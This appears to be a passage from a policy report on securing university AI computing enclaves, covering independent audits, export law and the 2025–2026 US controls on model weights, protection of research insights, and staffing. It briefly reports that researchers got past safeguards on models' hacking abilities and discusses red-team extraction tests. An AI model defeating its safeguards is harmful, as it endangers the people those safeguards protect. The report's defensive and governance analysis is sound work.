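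The study gives good reasons not to let organisations certify themselves. The US defence department at first accepted contractors' own statements that they met its cybersecurity rules. Auditors who examined a sample of contractors in 2019 found logins without a second factor, poor handling of known flaws and weak protection of controlled information. Many contractors now need an independent assessment. Health regulators also found widespread failures when they began auditing organisations that had largely assessed themselves.

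Outside checks can fail as well. Some scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The US programme for approving government cloud services became so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones. In health care, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose.

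Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which system produced the best security, because too little public data existed on how secure the organisations were. Their evidence on self-assessment is stronger, since auditors found specific protections missing. That evidence justifies an independent check but doesn't show who should carry it out.

The company that lends a model has a strong interest in checking the university's security and probably has the skill to do it. But doing the checks would give it power over the people evaluating its product. It could reject a critical research group on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine. A university that worked with five companies might also face five different inspections.

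A government body could apply one standard and might know about threats that it can't make public. But it could be slow. One US regulator went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. Few governments are likely to have enough specialists to inspect every university cluster, and most projects don't justify the specialists' attention.

A commercial assessor is the most practical choice for an enclave. The University of Florida has had one examine HiPerGator every two years since 2023. The draft of SP 800-234 advises choosing assessors who know clusters, since someone used to office networks may miss problems in the scheduler or storage and demand measures that would severely impair the machine. The university normally pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. A research funder could reduce this conflict by choosing the firm,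 and a company that lends a model to the university could have the right to read the full findings.

If a cluster will host unreleased weights from a near-frontier model, a government security agency should also approve the set-up. Few projects will need this, and the likely attackers include states, which a commercial firm may know little about. Public models need no inspection beyond the centre's normal security reviews.

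The assessor should test the system as well as read its policies, because a written checklist can't show whether the limits on copying work or whether anyone would notice a theft. RAND's SL4 includes repeated attempts to extract weights. A university could run a safer version at any security level by placing a worthless file the same size as the weights in the enclave and asking testers to get it out.

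Inspecting only the enclave keeps the work manageable. Mitch and colleagues similarly argue that when a campus building contains dangerous chemicals, controlling entry to the building makes more sense than fencing the campus. A small boundary also makes enforcement more realistic, because if an enclave fails its test, the centre can suspend the sensitive projects while thousands of other researchers continue to use the cluster.

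Two years between inspections is too long for this kind of work, given how much AI models improved at hacking during 2026 alone. A centre should repeat the practical test whenever it changes the enclave's network, storage or administrator access, and before it accepts a stronger model.

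## What academic openness makes hard

An enclave that passes inspection can still make research awkward. Researchers may need permission to share a file, install a program or bring in a colleague, all of which they would normally do without asking.

### Why researchers work in the open

Publication lets other scientists find mistakes and build on the results. Universities also hire and promote people largely for what they have published, so a doctoral student who spends three years on work that has to stay secret may have little to show an employer.

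Other researchers can check a result properly only if they can repeat the work. For an AI evaluation, they need the same weights, questions, settings and scoring program, because a small difference in any of these can change the score. Many journals and funders therefore expect authors to share their code and data.

Research groups are also international. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* argues that American universities thrive partly because they attract talented people from abroad, and that international teams built many of the most advanced models. A group that can't admit foreign students may struggle to find anyone with the right skills.

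Researchers want to run their own software because a new method usually begins as a program that nobody else has. The freedom to do so has also helped security, because academics found many of the side channels between GPUs by running unusual programs on ordinary machines. NVIDIA says it has since closed one of those channels.

### Fundamental research and export law

US policy has protected much of this openness since 1985, when the Reagan administration issued NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. This definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

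Under the directive, the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency has to classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. An agency can't normally ask a professor to keep unclassified results secret.

The administration feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use. But a 1982 study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that universities and open research contributed little to the losses. That finding is weak evidence about today's clusters, because it mostly concerned scientific communication, and a thief can now copy a whole model in minutes. The directive warned that the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with industry.

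The directive also allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early response in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole that a careful reading revealed. The Defense Department nevertheless reaffirmed the policy in 2010, as Aftergood (2010) reported in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*.

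If a university gives a foreign student on a US campus access to controlled technology, US export law treats this as an export to the student's country, or a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents and some people with protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, lists universities among the typical users of licences for such exports. However, most university research involves no deemed exports, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*.

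Technology or software that arises from fundamental research is exempt from the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exemption doesn't cover controlled technology given to the researchers, such as weights lent by a company. It also stops applying to a result once the researchers or their university decide to keep that result restricted.

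Under the second limit, a group that trains a hazardous biological model and responsibly withholds the weights may, perversely, bring them under export law, whereas publishing them would generally have kept them outside it. Whether the group then needs a licence depends on the item, the country and the intended use, and somebody has to find out before a foreign student opens the file.

The terms of a loan can cause the same problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that a project loses the exemption if it gives a sponsor the right to approve publication or accepts limits on its team members' citizenship. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* says a project also loses it if the contract requires the university to safeguard the data it generates. An agreement to keep evaluation transcripts secret could easily contain such a clause.

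The rules do let a sponsor check a draft for accidental disclosure of the sponsor's proprietary information. A developer could therefore ask a university to remove details of a model's architecture. If the developer could also block publication of an unflattering score, the university would lose the exemption.

Biological evaluations may fall under a second set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology. These also exempt fundamental research, but Oklahoma State University says a university loses the exemption if it accepts other restrictions on publishing the results. An article in Lawfare, an online law and security publication, warns that even an informal talk with foreign nationals about how a model could help turn anthrax into a weapon might need government authorisation. Confidential test results generally don't count as public information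 under either set of rules, so the answers that evaluators withhold as dangerous are the most likely to cause legal trouble.

### US controls on AI models since 2025

The US government has twice tried to apply export controls to advanced models, in different ways.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights |
| 13 May 2025 | The Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it |
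| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5 |
| 26 June 2026 | It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June 2026 | It lifted the controls on both models |

The 2025 rule covered unpublished weights from models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), put this threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per weight for each token of text. A 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 calculations, a sixteenth of the threshold.

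The rule did not cover open-weight models. It covered unpublished models derived from open ones only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 calculations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. Even 2.5 × 10^25 calculations would take all of Isambard-AI more than four months, assuming that its GPUs ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The rule would therefore hardly have affected universities that modified public models, but it could have affected those that borrowed frontier weights.

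The rule exempted deemed exports to foreign staff who were "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries or territories, but a visiting doctoral student might not have qualified. The administration dropped the rule two days before organisations had to comply, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

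The 2026 controls covered using a model as well as possessing its weights. They followed reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company had released Fable 5 widely that week.

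Lawyers disagree about whether the government had the power to do this. Another Lawfare article argues that weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself. But *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that a model's weights can stay on an American server while someone uses it over the internet. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside its export rules, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over such use. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether the department could have used its existing list of controlled items instead.

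A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls before a court had settled the question. Any future licensing system might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks a licensing system should include speech protections anyway.

The June shutdown showed a weakness in universities' reliance on a developer's own service, because a government order can end access in the middle of a study. Under US law, a British researcher in Bristol and a Canadian student in Boston without permanent residence or protected status are both foreign persons. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). A university could end up supplying this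 information about its students.

The longer-term rules are uncertain. As of October 2026, the administration had not published its new framework for advanced models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with other governments. A centre planning a year-long project with an unreleased model should therefore agree in advance on what happens if foreign members lose access.

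### Vetting, exports and repeatable results

Vetting conflicts with equal access most in small groups. If two members of a six-person group can't use a model, the others can't freely discuss the work at a weekly meeting, and the two may miss out on publications. A project that chooses members by nationality to avoid breaking export law can also lose its exemption from that law, which may put it in violation.

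Asking everyone about outside jobs, funding and military ties is fairer than screening by nationality because it treats colleagues equally. US research-security policy already takes this approach. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the government designed its current policy to deal with researchers who concealed ties to an adversary's military. Disclosure won't catch a careful liar or satisfy a law based on nationality, but it gives the university grounds to act if someone conceals a tie.

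Sharing data conflicts with reviewing exports when a journal asks for every answer a model gave and the enclave releases only scores. Researchers can often satisfy part of the request by publishing whether each answer was marked right or wrong. From 3,000 such marks, a reader could recalculate a score of 60 per cent and its margin of error, about 1.8 percentage points either way. An outside expert would still have to work inside the enclave to check the marking itself.

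When a model's weights are withheld, other groups cannot repeat an experiment on their own machines. The host can let a second group repeat it inside the enclave, but only if the host keeps the exact model, software and questions. If the loan requires the host to delete the model on the last day of the project, nobody can check the result later. It would be better for the developer to keep an identical copy for an agreed period and make it available if someone disputes the result.

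The conflict over software is easier to solve. A researcher may try ten packages in an afternoon, so requiring staff to approve each one would be impractical. But staff can let users install what they like from a large local collection if the enclave has no route to the internet, strict controls on what leaves it, and nothing valuable belonging to other people.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

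A research group can guard its model's weights perfectly and still reveal how to make a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of this problem, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. Such insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

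An operator can keep a model's weights on a few servers, but a research insight may exist in code, notes, slides and several people's memories at once. It may also be short enough to explain in a conversation. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was a compact idea, and its importance didn't make it any harder to leak. Limits on outgoing data can delay the theft of a large model for weeks, but they can't stop someone from describing an idea to another person.

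The RAND team consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights, including six missing from its earlier work on weights. The additions include drawing information out of staff in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources. These are informed judgements from a small group, but they fit universities well, since students leave every year and academics are expected to talk about their work.

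A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs data, computing power and skilled people to apply it. But the insight may improve several generations of models, whereas the weights are only one model. Techniques that take few resources to alter a finished model are a particular concern, because a small team could apply them to public weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for insights, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The first level adds little to ordinary good security. The table gives examples from the other four, with a judgement of how each example would affect a university.

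| Level | Examples of measures | Likely effect on a university (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers | Manageable, though some group meetings would have to change |
| 3 | Separate compartments with their own secrecy agreements; no personal devices | Hard for students, who often work on their own laptops |
| 4 | Review of publications; strict rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved places | Severe limits on conferences and collaboration |
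| 5 | No remote work; travel restrictions; living quarters on site | Incompatible with an ordinary academic department |

RAND presents these as ways to protect an insight if an organisation decides to, and takes no position on which insights should be secret. The experts agreed fairly well on the lower levels but disagreed about whether the higher ones were worth the lost productivity. The higher levels clearly aren't worth it for nearly all university research. A group that expects to discover something at level 4 should do that part of the work elsewhere, because a university that imposed these rules would lose many of the people and conversations that make it useful.

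### Who has the time and who is responsible

The research computing teams that have to operate all these controls are small. The University of Florida has about 200 users for each member of staff, and Isambard-AI has more than 100. Neither figure shows how many staff work on security, and many are presumably busy with failed jobs, storage and user support.

Reviewing exports alone could be a full-time job. If 20 sensitive projects each sent out two files a day and each file took ten minutes to check, the reviews would take nearly seven hours a day. A centre would need at least two trained reviewers to cover holidays, and they would need to know the research well enough to recognise a dangerous answer. Login security adds more work, since users who lose a second factor or let a certificate expire will ask for help.

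Security work is harder to fund than processors. A funder may pay for a machine once and leave the university to cover the salaries. Before buying the hardware, funders could ask how many staff can investigate an alert and how many hours a week they are on duty, which would be more useful than knowing the security budget.

Responsibility can be unclear even when there is enough money, because it is split among people and offices that each see only part of what is happening. A department may own some of the nodes, a computing centre may run them, and central IT may control the campus network and the login service. The project's leader decides who joins, the funder sets conditions, and a lawyer in another office handles export rules.

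A student may leave a project in June but remain at the university until September. The university has no reason to close the student's account, and the computing centre doesn't know that the student has left the project. Only the project's leader knows, and may not remember that the student can still open a borrowed model. The centre can reduce this risk by making project membership expire every three months unless the leader renews it. Leaders will find this annoying, but each renewal takes only a few minutes.

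Responsibilities in an emergency need to be clearer, as RIKEN's plan to redivide duties with its contractor suggests. The person on duty must be able to disconnect the enclave without asking the department or funder. The university should also name someone to accept the risk of hosting sensitive work who is senior enough to refuse a prestigious project when the centre can't staff it.

*Research Security in Science and Technology* (Pernin, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader framework for researchers, institutions and funders, based on disclosure, governance and protecting results. It could help a university organise its policies, but a cluster's staff also need a contact list with names and telephone numbers.

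### The arguments for openness and for restriction

The case for openness is strong when researchers are studying a powerful company's product. If only developers and the partners they choose can study the best models, everyone else has to trust them about the dangers. Academics can build careers on finding faults in models whose developers may prefer flattering results. METR's investigation of OpenAI shows the value of outside access, but also its limits, because OpenAI had a say in what the investigators could publish.

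Universities also have little bargaining power. An article in Just Security argues that most of them will never be able to build a frontier model and that many can't afford to depend entirely on proprietary ones. Strict security rules would make this worse, because only rich universities could afford to hire an export lawyer and build a secure enclave, and poorer ones would have to stop doing the research. Over time, fewer people would understand how advanced models work, and most of those who did would work for the companies that sell them.

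People outside universities need information too. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes regulators who want to understand possible harms and copyright holders who want to know how others use their work. Controls can also damage the country that imposes them. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, says the consequences of controlling too much are as dire as those of controlling too little.

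The argument for restriction starts from the fact that a leak can't be undone, whereas a university that withholds a model today can still publish it next year. Waiting is therefore sensible when researchers don't yet know what the model can do. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of a model as soon as they publish its weights. A leak has the same result, but without anyone having decided that the benefits were worth it.

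The people who benefit from a study are also rarely the ones a leak would harm. Researchers gain a publication and the university gains prestige, while the victims of a resulting cyberattack or epidemic could be anywhere. A university that judges the risk for itself will therefore probably accept too much. For similar reasons, Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish.

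The argument that a leak cannot be undone is weak for public models and much stronger for an unreleased frontier model or a biological model with abilities that no public model has. For those models, it justifies guarding weights and hazardous answers. It is a poor reason to keep a company's bad test results secret or to exclude foreign students from an entire field, since neither does much to prevent a leak.

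### Testing the compromises

A group can stage its release by publishing its main finding immediately and withholding dangerous details until a fixed date. This works for software flaws and for model weights that public models will soon surpass, but not for harmful biological instructions, which remain dangerous. Export rules allow this because results can qualify as fundamental research again once all restrictions on publishing them have ended.

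Companies also release models in stages, and academics may have to wait. In June 2026, the first outside organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. That was a reasonable priority in an emergency. If the same order became routine, independent researchers would see each model only after the important decisions about it had been made. Developers could avoid this by reserving some early places for academics and letting someone else choose who fills them.

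Researchers can study a model through its developer's interface, which keeps the weights off the cluster and lets a small department work with a model it couldn't afford to run. However, the results may become impossible to repeat once the developer retires the model.

A contract can partly solve this. The developer can promise to keep a numbered version available for two years, give notice before withdrawing it and leave the researchers free to publish, but it can't promise that a government won't intervene.

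One well-protected national enclave could serve many universities. Suppose ten universities each hold a copy of a model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 per cent. A single enclave would be safer if its annual risk was below that. It would attract more capable attackers, but it could also afford better defences. Five people could staff one enclave around the clock, while ten enclaves would need 50.

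A shared enclave also makes replication easier, because a second group can work on the same copy of the model. The enclave's main weakness is the power held by whoever decides who gets in. Applicants should be able to read the criteria, expect an answer within a few weeks and appeal to someone outside the enclave. Including foreign collaborators would still be difficult, and a British enclave that held American weights might still need the US government's permission if US export controls on weights returned.

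Publishing a method without the weights protects a model well when training is expensive, since most readers couldn't afford to carry it out. Other scientists can still examine the reasoning and test the method on a smaller model. Withholding the weights offers much less protection when the method only alters a public model. Training on 10 million tokens takes about 1.5 million times less computing than training the same model on 15 trillion, so a reader with modest equipment may be able to reproduce the withheld weights.

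When a research group finds that a safeguard fails, the sensitive part is the method used to defeat it. The group can publish that the safeguard failed and how it measured the failure, while giving the full method only to the developer and to reviewers who agree to keep it private. Readers will have to trust those reviewers more than usual, so at least one should repeat the experiment inside the enclave before the paper appears.
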